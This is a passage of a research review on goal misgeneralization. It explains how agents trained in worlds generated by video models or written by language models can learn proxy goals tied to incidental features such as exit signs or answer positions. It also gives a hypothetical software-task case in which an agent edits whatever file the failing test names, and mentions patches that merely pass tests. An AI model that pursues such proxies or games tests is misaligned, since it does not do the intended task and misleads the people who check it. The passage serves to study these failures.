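| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so only 0.5 remains to be learned, and red and cross share it equally. The cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. The diamond keeps its value because no diamond appears in the second stage.

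The real agents showed these effects. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less, and red more, than an agent trained only on the red cross. One trained on a blue diamond and then a cross of another colour still preferred blue objects and diamonds. Psychologists call the same effect *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later appears with the tone. Brown and Young note the resemblance to the 1972 Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning, which explains blocking in much the same way.

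The fitted matrix also accounts for the puzzle of the red cross and the red diamond. Starting from zero, it assigns about two-thirds of a red cross's value to shape and a third to colour, but about 56% of a red diamond's value to colour.

The model's average error, measured as the divergence between predicted and observed choices, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the last training stage had an error of 0.204, so earlier stages matter. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153. Order had a strong effect when the two goals shared a feature, but it accounted for little of the variation overall. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two, with an error of 0.185.

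If the exit-finding agent learned this way, the order in which its designer corrected the training worlds could matter a great deal. Suppose the agent first trains in buildings where every exit has a green sign, so that the door and the sign each supply half of the value. The designer notices and continues training in buildings with no signs. The door's value rises to 1, but the sign's value stays at 0.5 because there is no sign to learn about. Buildings with a green sign in the wrong place would work better, because in Brown and Young's equations a distractor, such as this sign, adds a term that lowers the value of its features.

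The reward curve may not show which goal the agent has learned. When Brown and Young changed the goal between stages, performance often dropped and then recovered quickly. For some pairs of goals, performance didn't drop because the new goal had a feature that the agent was already pursuing. A designer could easily read this smooth transition as a sign that the agent had understood the task.

Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Their model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may not hold for "exit". They also did not test whether much longer training reduces a network's reliance on the easiest features, as work they mention suggests it can.

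### Whether an instruction settles it

Unlike these agents, one built on a pretrained language or vision model already has some knowledge of exits, and its designer can tell it to go to the exit. Both goals earn a reward of 1, but the instruction specifies only one of them. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues more broadly that agents that call a language model repeatedly and keep their goals as readable text help to resolve goal misgeneralization.

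Robotics offers the most direct test. A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy built on a pretrained model that handles both images and text. It receives a camera image and an instruction, and predicts the robot's movements from its internal representation of them. Developers usually train it to imitate recordings of successful attempts at a task instead of training it with reward, but several goals can still fit the training data.

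For several years, researchers have seen policies ignore their instructions. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) altered instructions so severely that a policy able to understand them should have failed. The models' performance barely changed, though changes to their visual input did affect it. In *InSpire* (2025), a small vision-language-action model went straight to a drawer it had often seen in training, whatever the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reproduces the problem under controlled conditions by training policies on two tasks, each with its own visual cue, and then pairing one task's cue with the other task's instruction. The baseline policy followed the cue.

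*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) give the same mathematical explanation. Let v now be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Assume that the scene almost determines the instruction, so that the remaining uncertainty H(ℓ | v) is at most some small number ε. The information that the instruction adds about the action is then

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε.

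The best policy that ignores the instruction therefore has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses it. If scenes with a drawer come with "open the drawer" in 99% of recordings and one other instruction in the rest, ε is about 0.056 in natural-log units. The two papers add that a policy without language is simpler and that training tends towards it. This last step is an argument about inductive bias and does not follow from the inequality, which only limits how much ignoring the instruction raises the training loss.

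*APT*'s argument is relevant to the objection because it assumes that gradient descent starts from a random *action expert*, the part of the network that produces movements. The vision-language part may already encode what a drawer is, but the action expert still has to learn from the recordings what to do with that information. As a remedy, *APT* proposes pretraining the action expert as well.

The inequality is even less favourable to the exit-finding agent. If its instruction is "go to the exit" in every level, H(ℓ | v) is zero, and a policy that ignores the instruction does no worse in training. The word "exit" can then steer the agent away from green signs only if the pretrained network already associates the word with doors and training preserves that association. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) cites several studies in which robot training weakened the model's inherited visual and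 language abilities. It also cautions that a network may not use the named object to choose its actions, even if researchers can identify that object from the network's internal state.

An agent can also respond to the words of an instruction and still get the goal wrong. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested instructions that identified a target by position (top or bottom) or by colour (red or blue), in layouts that recombined the two. Nvidia's robot model GR00T-N1.6 went for the right target 100% of the time when the instruction gave a position and 5% of the time when it gave a colour. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the colour errors were systematic. The word "red" triggered a learned movement, such as moving down, whether or not the red object was in that direction. The instruction had itself become an incidental feature, tied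 to where red objects had been in training.

This makes it harder to fix the problem by getting the model to pay more attention to language. *LangForce* (2026) takes that approach, contrasting the policy with a version that sees only the image, and reports better results in ambiguous and unfamiliar scenes, including on real robots. But *Seeing Is Not Reaching* notes that stronger language conditioning need not help a policy that responds to an instruction by retrieving a familiar trajectory. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) works on the visual side, training the policy to predict features of future frames that stay the same when the visual style changes. This method averaged 69.1% success on LIBERO-Plus, a robustness test, 11.4 points above the best alternative. Some of the remaining failures were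 presumably failures of skill, so this figure does not measure how often the policies pursued a wrong goal.

These results refute the claim that pretraining and a clear instruction are enough in general. They are weaker evidence about agents that use a language model without further training in generated worlds. Even so, *More examples of goal misgeneralization* points out that the failure can occur in any learning system, and Gopher's needless questions are an example. Once a developer trains such an agent on generated levels, being able to read its goal no longer guarantees much about what it will do, because training can change how the model responds to the same text.

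Pretraining could still help by giving the intended goal a head start. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that behaves as a weighted mixture of fixed policies, where reinforcement learning changes only the weights. They prove that the weights of policies with less than the maximum reward shrink towards zero. Among policies that tie for the maximum, the ratio of a larger weight to a smaller one keeps growing, because the policy that the model already follows more often receives more of the reinforcement.

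Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated the selection effect, though not a tie between goals, in Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They fine-tuned it to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The model initially used each name about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers on A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The researchers built the two characters deliberately and do not expect natural failures to look much like this.

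If real pretrained agents behave at all like the mixture, their tendencies before training in generated worlds affect which goal they learn. If a model starts out heading for doors slightly more often than for green signs, training in worlds where the two coincide would strengthen that preference. The same levels, instruction and reward would make a model with the opposite tendency seek signs more.

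## How can a video-trained world model tie a goal to an incidental feature?

A video-trained world model may learn from its footage to put a green sign over every exit, and its method of generating scenes can strengthen the pattern. The people who recorded the footage also bias it, because they were usually on their way somewhere. When the training worlds reward reaching the exit and reaching the sign equally, an agent's earlier tendencies can determine which goal it learns.

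### From footage to a generated exit

A video clip of an office exit also shows a sign, a corridor and carpet. A model trained to reproduce such clips approximates the joint distribution of everything in them, p(exit, sign, corridor, carpet, …). The prompt "an office floor with an exit" specifies only the office and the exit, so the model samples the rest from p(sign, corridor, carpet, … | office, exit). If 90% of the office exits in the footage have a green sign, and the model has learned the distribution perfectly, 90% of the office exits it generates will have one too.

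Captions in image datasets mention some pairs of objects together more often than others. *DOS* (2025), which examines why image models fail at prompts with several objects, measures this for each pair by dividing the number of captions that mention both objects by the number that mention at least one. Pairs that typically appear against different backgrounds scored significantly lower than pairs with similar backgrounds, and the paper attributes some of the models' failures to this imbalance. It also cites a dataset in which over 63% of captions contain fewer than three noun phrases, so captions probably leave out much of what a picture shows. If a picture captioned "man leaving an office" also shows a sign, a model trained on it can connect the sign with leaving an office even though no caption mentions a sign.

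*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives everyday examples of things image models add that the prompt didn't mention. A prompt for "a horse" might consistently produce a rider as well, and "a street with cars" may include pedestrians. These examples are illustrations, not measurements, but people who test video models also guard against such additions. For *Physics-IQ Verified*, a revised physics test for video models, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) added a line to every prompt stating that the scene contains only the described setup and actions.

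A designer who suspected the sign could ask for exits without one, but the model might add it anyway. Rädsch and colleagues phrased all their instructions positively because many models handle negations poorly, and some providers advise against them. Two trustworthiness benchmarks test whether models can depart from the statistics of their training data. *MMDT* (2025), for image models, uses frequent pairs such as a surfboard and a beach, and rare ones such as an apple and a traffic light. *VMDT* (2025), for video models, includes prompts that name an object and ask the model to leave out something that often accompanies it. *VMDT* reports that even pairs with low counts in its video captions seemed to co-occur, so its rare pairs are all combinations that never appeared together.

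### How sampling sharpens a tendency

Many generators do not draw directly from the distribution they have learned. Developers choose settings that favour likely outputs, because these tend to look better or match the prompt more closely. A simple way to model this is to square the two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, and renormalize:

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 98.8%.

The share of exits without a sign falls from 10% to 1.2%, or from 10,000 to about 1,200 in a set of 100,000 levels. Exceptions changed what agents learned at a share of at most 2% in CoinRun and about 10% in some later mazes, so a drop of this size could matter.

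Squaring idealizes two common techniques. Sampling at a *temperature* T raises each probability to the power 1/T before renormalizing, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them. A milder temperature of 0.8 would give about 94%. *Diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, typically use *guidance*. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) write the distribution that guidance aims for as

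p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)^w,

where x is the image, y is the prompt and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, this is the ordinary conditional distribution. A larger w gives more weight to images that fit the prompt especially well.

Suppose the sign is the only feature that affects how well an image fits the prompt "exit". Let O₁ be the odds of a sign at an exit, here 9 to 1, and O₀ the odds of a sign in the model's scenes in general. The formula then gives odds of

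O_w = O₀ · (O₁ / O₀)^w.

For w = 2, the result depends on how common signs are elsewhere:

| Scenes in general with a green sign | Generated exits with a green sign |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 98.8% |
| 95% | 81.0% |

The middle row matches the result of squaring. The first row is more realistic, since most indoor scenes have no exit sign in view. Guidance therefore has little effect on a carpet that is equally common everywhere, but it strengthens features that are more common at exits than elsewhere, and those features also make the best proxies for the goal.

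Kim and colleagues used the image model FLUX.2 to generate portraits of people in 33 occupations, varying the guidance scale from 1 (no guidance) to 5. For the average occupation, the share of women varied by 15.9 percentage points across scales. They then compared low and high scales for 25 occupations with known workforce statistics, using four prompt templates for each. Guidance increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 96.2% of cases for mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6% for mostly female ones.

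The researchers explain this asymmetry the same way they explain the last row of the table. FLUX.2 tends to generate women when it has no prompt, and guidance pushes the output away from this baseline. If women appeared in about 63% or more of an occupation's images at a low guidance scale, stronger guidance tended to raise that share, and otherwise to lower it. When the researchers corrected the baseline, this threshold moved to 50% and the asymmetry shrank.

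The number of steps a diffusion model takes to generate an image can also affect how often an incidental feature appears. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits, 90% of which had a background colour assigned to that digit. The model put fewer than 90% of its digits on the matching colour when it generated images in a few steps, and more than 90% when it used many. In Stable Diffusion's portraits of a lawyer, the share showing the stereotypical gender varied between 94.9% and 98.7% with the number of steps, and it kept rising after a quality score had levelled off. Someone who increased the number of steps to get cleaner pictures could therefore also get more green signs.

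Other work has reported amplified correlations between objects and their surroundings. Roos and colleagues cite a study in which human annotators found that a diffusion model trained on the Waterbirds dataset had strengthened the dataset's link between bird type and background. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) uses diffusion models' tendency to reproduce the bias within each class to train a deliberately biased auxiliary model, as a step towards an unbiased classifier.

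Apparent amplification can also come from the prompt. Roos and colleagues describe a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared the gender ratios in Stable Diffusion's output with those in its training data. Much of the difference disappeared once they accounted for the mismatch between detailed training captions and short test prompts. The share of generated exits with signs should therefore be compared with the share in footage that matches the prompt, which may differ from the 90% for exits in general. Captions may be more likely to include "exit" when a sign with that word is visible, in which case a short prompt would already select for signs before any sharpening.

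These measurements all come from image models. Diffusion video models can use the same kind of guidance, so the mechanism should apply to them too, but the size of the effect will depend on the model and its settings.

### Footage of people who know where they are going

People leaving a building in a video game, or while filming, look towards the exit and walk to it. Their footage will have many clips in which an exit sign grows larger in the middle of the picture, and few in which someone sees a sign and turns around.

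This can weaken the link between an agent's actions and what the world model shows next. Let s be the current view, a the action and s′ the next view, and let π(a | s) be how often the recorded people take each action. The footage then contains each transition with frequency

T_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s),

where T is the true effect of each action. Suppose people who see a sign at the end of a corridor walk forward in 97% of clips. A model that ignores the action and always brings the sign closer is then right 97% of the time. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) prove the limiting case: if the state fully determines the recorded action, a model that ignores actions can have zero training error.

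An agent trained inside such a model could earn its reward just by finding a sign, because once a sign came into view, the model would show the agent reaching the exit whichever key it pressed. The agent would not have to learn how to get from a sign to a door, and nothing would penalize it for heading to a sign above a blocked passage.

*AnyGoal* tests how far world models depend on the goals in their training recordings. Nam and colleagues built eight variants of four simulated tasks, changing the goals but not the physics. In the original Push-T task, for example, the expert pushes a T-shaped block into a fixed position. In Avoid-T, the agent must move to a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must place the block on top of the target in a different orientation, and in Push-T Antigoal, it must push the block away. The researchers also checked statistically that each factor,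 such as the agent's position or action, was within the range of the training data, and only the combinations were rare or new.

They trained each world model on the original recordings, then used it for planning. A search procedure tried 300 action sequences at a time in the world model, kept the 30 best and generated new candidates from them, repeating this 30 times before it executed a plan in the real simulator. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes for four of the eight models:

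| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Predictor with true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training goal) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 100 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Push-T Antigoal | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 81.3 |

LeWorldModel learns its own representation of images, while DINO-WM uses a large pretrained vision model. Sensorimotor World Model also has to infer the action between consecutive images, which encourages it to keep information about actions. That may explain why it did well on Avoid-T, but it scored lowest of the four models on Stack-T. DriftWorld, which generates pixels directly, fell from 43.3% on Push-T to zero on Avoid-T.

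The predictor in the last column complicates the explanation that models ignore actions. It received the objects' exact positions and angles instead of images, and it handled Avoid-T perfectly after training on the same one-sided behaviour. It evidently learned what movements do, so much of the image-based models' difficulty with Avoid-T must come from how they represent unfamiliar combinations of objects. Exact states helped less where the agent had to manipulate objects. After training on recordings of a robot inserting a peg, the same predictor succeeded in 74% of insertion episodes but only 16.7% of removal episodes.

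Nam and colleagues tested more directly whether LeWorldModel neglects actions by holding the state fixed, substituting other actions and measuring how much the model's internal prediction changed. The prediction changed less in regions where the expert's goal strongly constrained what the expert did. In Push-T, for example, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it, but an agent avoiding the block has to do something else. The researchers note that low sensitivity to actions does not always mean the prediction is wrong.

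More data can help a lot. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) compares two world models of Four Rooms, a small navigation game, trained on recordings of the same expert. With 150 recordings, the model repeated the expert's most likely move almost regardless of the action it received. With 300,000, it responded to actions almost perfectly. The larger set must have included enough cases where the expert acted differently in similar places. If people always walked towards the sign, more recordings of them would not help. The paper suggests that today's largest video models may still be in the low-data regime for actions, despite their enormous training sets.

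Internet video also has no record of which keys anyone pressed. Developers can train a model to infer a substitute, called a *latent action*, from the change between frames, but the latent action may include features of the scene as well as the movement. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) reports that reducing this visual bias helped world models with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters follow actions better. In *OnlineWM*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard training objective often encourages spurious correlations because it only trains the model to match the recordings. They propose training on the outcomes of different actions from identical starting states. A simulator can supply these outcomes, but ordinary footage never returns to exactly the same state.

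### What video models rely on in unfamiliar scenes

Early tests gave little support to the objection that a good enough video model learns how the world works and so would not need to depend on superficial patterns. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 physical experiments and asked models to continue the videos for five seconds. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes, so a model that continues the usual pattern will show too many falling. The best model scored 29.5%, where 100% is the agreement between two real recordings of the same experiment. A model's visual realism was unrelated to its performance on the physics.

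Rädsch and colleagues found that 69 of the test's 198 prompts were unclear and that 59 of its 198 reference videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. Their corrections considerably changed the ranking of six newer models; the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the old and new orders was 0.46. Faults in the test, rather than the models, may therefore explain some of the gap in the original scores.

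Video models did much better in a more recent experiment. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six video models on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training objective was to reproduce the video, with no term for the laws of mechanics. Before fine-tuning, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterwards, all six reproduced the lamp's resonance, its strong response to shaking near its natural frequency.

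Five models also reproduced a subtler law, but only Wan could do so from a single image. A wide swing takes longer than a narrow one, by 7.1% at 60° compared with 10°, yet this and related effects made up only 0.74% of the lamp's squared displacement in training. The researchers also halved, switched or stopped the shaking partway through, in ways unlike any training clip. Wan followed 60 of these 63 changes accurately, which a model that only replayed familiar clips could not have done.

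The same experiment shows that a model can rely on a different cue from the one its user expects. The models received the pendulum's length both as a number and in the picture, and the two always agreed during training. When the researchers supplied wrong numbers, the models took the timing of the swing from the picture, so a user could not have adjusted the swing by changing the number.

Another model, Hunyuan, had learned how the lamp swings but did not always reproduce the motion. It continued the swing correctly when given two seconds of video ending with the lamp raised to 60°, but left the lamp frozen in the air when given a single image of it in that position. Li and colleagues attribute the error to a failure to infer the lamp's state from one image. Every training sequence began with the lamp at rest, so Hunyuan may have learned to treat a lone starting image as a sign that nothing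 is moving.

Accurate physics would solve only part of the problem for the exit-finding agent. The laws of motion determine how a scene changes, but very little of what is in it. A world model could simulate every door hinge correctly and still put a green sign over nearly every door that leads outside.

### From a biased world to a wrong goal

None of the experiments discussed so far follows a correlation from recorded footage, through a learned world model, into an agent's goal, so the possibility of the whole sequence is inferred from studies of its parts. Kim and colleagues and Roos and colleagues measured what image generators produce but did not train agents on it. Nam and colleagues used their world models for planning and did not train agents inside them. Langosco and colleagues' agents acquired proxy goals, but in hand-coded worlds. The SIMA Team did not test for a proxy goal in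 Genie 3's worlds.

The inference could fail in a particular case, because a world model also generates exceptions to the correlation, and losing reward on a small share of them may be enough for an agent to learn the right goal. The model's errors could also help. If a sign drifts to another wall while the exit stays where it was, heading for the sign no longer leads to the exit.

Generating a world frame by frame could also make the problem worse. In a program with a fixed map, the agent's actions don't affect whether there is an exit beneath a green light at the end of a corridor. Genie 3 has no such map. If it has learned that green signs mark exits, it may generate an exit when an agent walks towards a vague green glow. A green light from a pharmacy could turn into an exit sign as the agent gets closer. The agent would be rewarded for following the light, and green light would keep leading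 to exits inside the model. One might expect this from the way these models work, but no experiment cited here has tested it.

A direct test would not need a very large model. A researcher could record a scripted player in CoinRun with the coin at the end of 90% of levels and in a random place in the other 10%, then train a world model on the recordings and count how often it puts the coin at the end. They could then train one agent in the world model and another in the original game with the same 90% share, and move the coin for both. Langosco and colleagues' results suggest that the agent trained in the original game would go for the coin. If the agent trained in the world model ran past it, the world model would be the likely cause. Repeating the experiment with recordings of a player that often turns back would help show how much of the effect came from the player's behaviour.

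## Do worlds and tasks written by language models share hidden regularities?

A language model that writes a training world as code has to choose many details that its instructions don't specify, such as which room holds the key. If it makes the same choices in thousands of levels, an agent can use the pattern to find the reward. Language models do repeat themselves, although most of the evidence comes from metaphors, quiz questions and random numbers rather than training worlds.

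### How a language model writes a level

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, present DiCode, a system that writes training levels for Craftax. In this survival game, an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights its way down through a series of floors. Qwen3-235B, a language model with openly available weights, writes the levels in a repeating cycle:

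1. **Choose a parent.** DiCode picks an earlier level that the agent solves at least half the time, provided the agent solves each of that level's existing offspring less than a quarter of the time. Among these candidates, it picks in proportion to *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.
2. **Describe a new level.** The language model receives the parent's description, the agent's success rates on the parent and in the ordinary game, and instructions for changing the level. It writes a new description in plain language.
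3. **Write the code.** In a second call, the model turns the description into a Python program, with the help of example programs that resemble the parent. The program sets the layout and the agent's starting inventory, and it can change rules such as how much damage an enemy does. It also defines the goal as a combination of the game's achievements.
4. **Check that it runs.** The agent plays for a few steps, and DiCode discards any program that crashes. This check does not establish that the level can be solved, which only becomes clear from the agent's success rate.
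5. **Train.** A fifth of the training budget goes to the ordinary game and the rest to new and archived levels. Archived levels return more often if they have high learnability or have gone unused for a long time.

The agent keeps the game's usual rewards and gets a large bonus for completing the level's goal. Without the bonus, the agent ignored the goal and collected easy rewards for food and resources. The language model then received a low success rate, which could equally have meant that the level was too hard.

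After two billion steps, DiCode's agents averaged a return of 48.55 in 1,024 new worlds from the ordinary game, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. When the language model wrote levels without seeing a parent or any success rates, the average fell to 41.12.

Many of the early levels had pre-built workstations, a fuller inventory and resources close by, and later levels removed some of this help. Until then, a goal such as making iron armour tended to come with a workstation near the start, and an agent could have learned to rely on it. The ordinary game offers no such help, so training on it should have weakened this reliance, and the reliance would have shown up in the final test if it hurt the agent's performance. If an agent sees only generated worlds, its designer has neither the corrective training nor the test.

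Developers use similar methods to write tasks for agents that operate software. *EnvScaler* (2026) gives each task an initial state and a set of functions that check the final state. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), a language model explores an application and its database before proposing tasks. To score an attempt, the system compares the database before and after, and another language model judges whether the task called for that change.

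### Why one level resembles the next

Part of the explanation is preference training, in which people compare a chatbot's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. According to *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), people systematically favour familiar text, so this training pushes models towards typical answers.

A short calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before preference training. Suppose that, among equally good answers, raters' taste for the familiar adds a reward of α log π₀(y), and that training also applies a penalty of strength β for moving away from π₀. The best policy is then

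π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β).

When α = β, this squares the probabilities, as a sampling temperature of 0.5 would. If a model originally put the key in the last of four rooms 60% of the time and chose equally among the other three otherwise, it would now choose the last room 87% of the time.

Other stages of training besides preference training can also skew a model's choices. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities and measured the gap between the requested and actual frequencies, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the gap was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement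 learning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it, so the contribution of each stage may depend on the model or the measure.

Some regularities in a model's writing come from particular training documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and the name Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

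Prompts add their own regularities. *Fara-1.5* gives its task writer a small bank of human-written examples for each category to anchor the style. DiCode supplies a parent level and programs that resemble it. If the examples all put the exit in the east wall, the new levels may do so too, and each can pass the feature on to the levels generated from it unless a new description changes it.

Filters based on success rates can then remove the exceptions. Suppose an agent that relies on a cue solves 60% of levels where the cue is right and 2% of levels where it is wrong. The learnability scores are 0.24 and about 0.02. If 10% of the generated levels have a misleading cue, and a system samples levels in proportion to learnability, misleading levels will make up only about 0.9% of the sample. The same rule can help later. Once the agent solves 98% of the levels with a reliable cue and 10% of the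 misleading ones, the misleading levels make up about a third of the sample.

A filter with a fixed score range would not make this correction while the agent still fails nearly all the misleading levels. *The Trinity* (2026), a system that improves the software around a language model without changing the model's weights, admits generated worlds only if a screening agent scores in a middle band. If that agent relied on the cue, the filter would exclude most of the levels that could reveal this from training.

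### How much do models repeat themselves?

Telling the model to put the key in a random room may not spread the key evenly across rooms. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of calls. Raising the sampling temperature would not solve the problem. For one of the larger gaps they measured between the top two options, a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

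A program can avoid this problem by calling a random number generator. If the language model writes a line that draws the key's room at the start of each episode, every room is equally likely, whichever numbers the model itself tends to pick. DiCode's programs produce a new layout for every episode. But the model's biases can still affect everything the program keeps fixed, such as a chest that always appears two squares from the key.

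The largest of these studies of repetition is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 70 models. The researchers gave the models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They turned every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs by cosine similarity, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

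These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, since any two answers to the same request share a topic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the models. Pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. Neither team had human answers for comparison.

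For a training world, the share of the most common choice matters more than average similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river, down from 90.2% among the 43 original models. A generator that favored one room for the key this strongly would still put it elsewhere in 10% to 20% of levels. In CoinRun and some later mazes, exceptions at that rate or lower changed what agents learned, so a bias this strong might do little harm. GPT-4o's preference for 7 would be more worrying because only 3% of calls were exceptions.

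*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can be too varied rather than too repetitive compared with the data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

### When a habit predicts the reward

The closest measured case comes from multiple-choice questions, where the position of the right answer determines which choice earns a reward. Tang, Duan and Cai (*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, 2026) had ten language models write questions about school subjects and news articles, and five vision-language models write questions about images. Nothing in the task favoured one position, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put the right answer at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Llama models tended to put it at A in two of the three tasks. Nearly all the models underused D.

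An agent trained on these questions could score above 25% without reading them, by using the position of the right answer. It would still gain by learning the answers, because position only partly predicts which one is right. Removing the letters moved more of the right answers into first place. Tang and colleagues could also partly predict the right answer's position from a model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model had written any of the options.

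A hypothetical grid world shows how a stronger regularity could arise. A language model describes each level as a short story that ends with the agent finding a key. In one level, the agent passes through a pantry, a library and a workshop before finding the key in the vault. The program lays out the rooms from left to right in the order of the description. The room names change from level to level, but the key is always in the rightmost room. An agent that goes there and picks up whatever it finds earns full reward.

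In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Liu and David (2026) use a genetic algorithm, rather than a language model, to vary a grid world in which a fire engine crosses a four-by-four map and avoids burning tiles. Their constraints require every map to be solvable, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. An agent could earn the reward for reaching the goal by heading for that corner, without learning to recognize the goal tile.

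In a hypothetical set of software tasks, a language model writes small programs, plants a bug in each and names the failing test after the buggy file. A bug in `currency.py`, for example, gets a test called `test_currency`. An agent trained on these tasks can learn to edit whichever file the failing test is named after. In a real project, `test_checkout` might fail because of a rounding error in `currency.py`, and this agent would edit the checkout code. If further tests check the rounding, the agent gets no reward for its edit, and its behaviour is goal misgeneralization. If a patch to the checkout code can pass the only test, the reward itself is wrong.

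Language models put regular procedures into tasks of this kind. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that tasks derived from a model's own workflow often specify too much, for example by telling the agent to check the logs, verify the state of the database and then roll back the change. In that work, a model rewrites these requests to be vaguer, as in "The checkout service is returning 500 errors again." This removes the procedure from the instruction, but the same procedure may still solve the task. If rolling back works in most of the generated outages, an agent could learn to roll back whenever something breaks.

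### Varied themes with the same hiding place

Developers usually check that generated environments differ. They often compare task descriptions or code, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*. *Agent World Model* (2026) computes embeddings of the descriptions, database structures and tools of 1,000 environments, and finds that diversity stays stable as the collection grows. *EnvScaler* plots the themes of its 191 environments and notes that they are widely scattered. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates business tasks, counts 2,313 environments and 1,438 industries among the 3,200 tasks in one training run.

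A collection could do well on all these measures and still hide the goal in the same place every time. Let F be the place that an incidental feature points to, and G the place where the goal is. An agent that follows the feature goes wrong only when the two differ, so the relevant quantity is

d = P(F ≠ G).

If a set of levels has 1,000 equally common themes and the key is always in the last room, the entropy of the themes, a standard measure of variety, is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, but d is zero. If the levels all share one theme and the key is placed at random in one of four rooms, the entropy of the themes is zero, but the rule "go to the last room" fails in three-quarters of the levels.

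Some measures of diversity go beyond surface features to the reasoning a task requires or the abilities agents use. *ReSyn* (2026) uses a language model to describe the reasoning and constraints in each of 1,000 tasks, then groups similar descriptions and calculates the entropy of the groups. Zhu and colleagues recorded agents in 200 environments and used GPT-5 to divide their behaviour into abilities. They found 72 core abilities and could cover them with a selection of 30 environments. Training on such a selection could beat training on the full collection, and adding more types of environment under a fixed computing budget sometimes made agents worse.

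Even this does not measure d. One of their example abilities is "identifying the target position". An environment can appear to exercise that ability even if the target is always in the same corner, so the agent never needs to identify its position.

### Ways to get more varied levels

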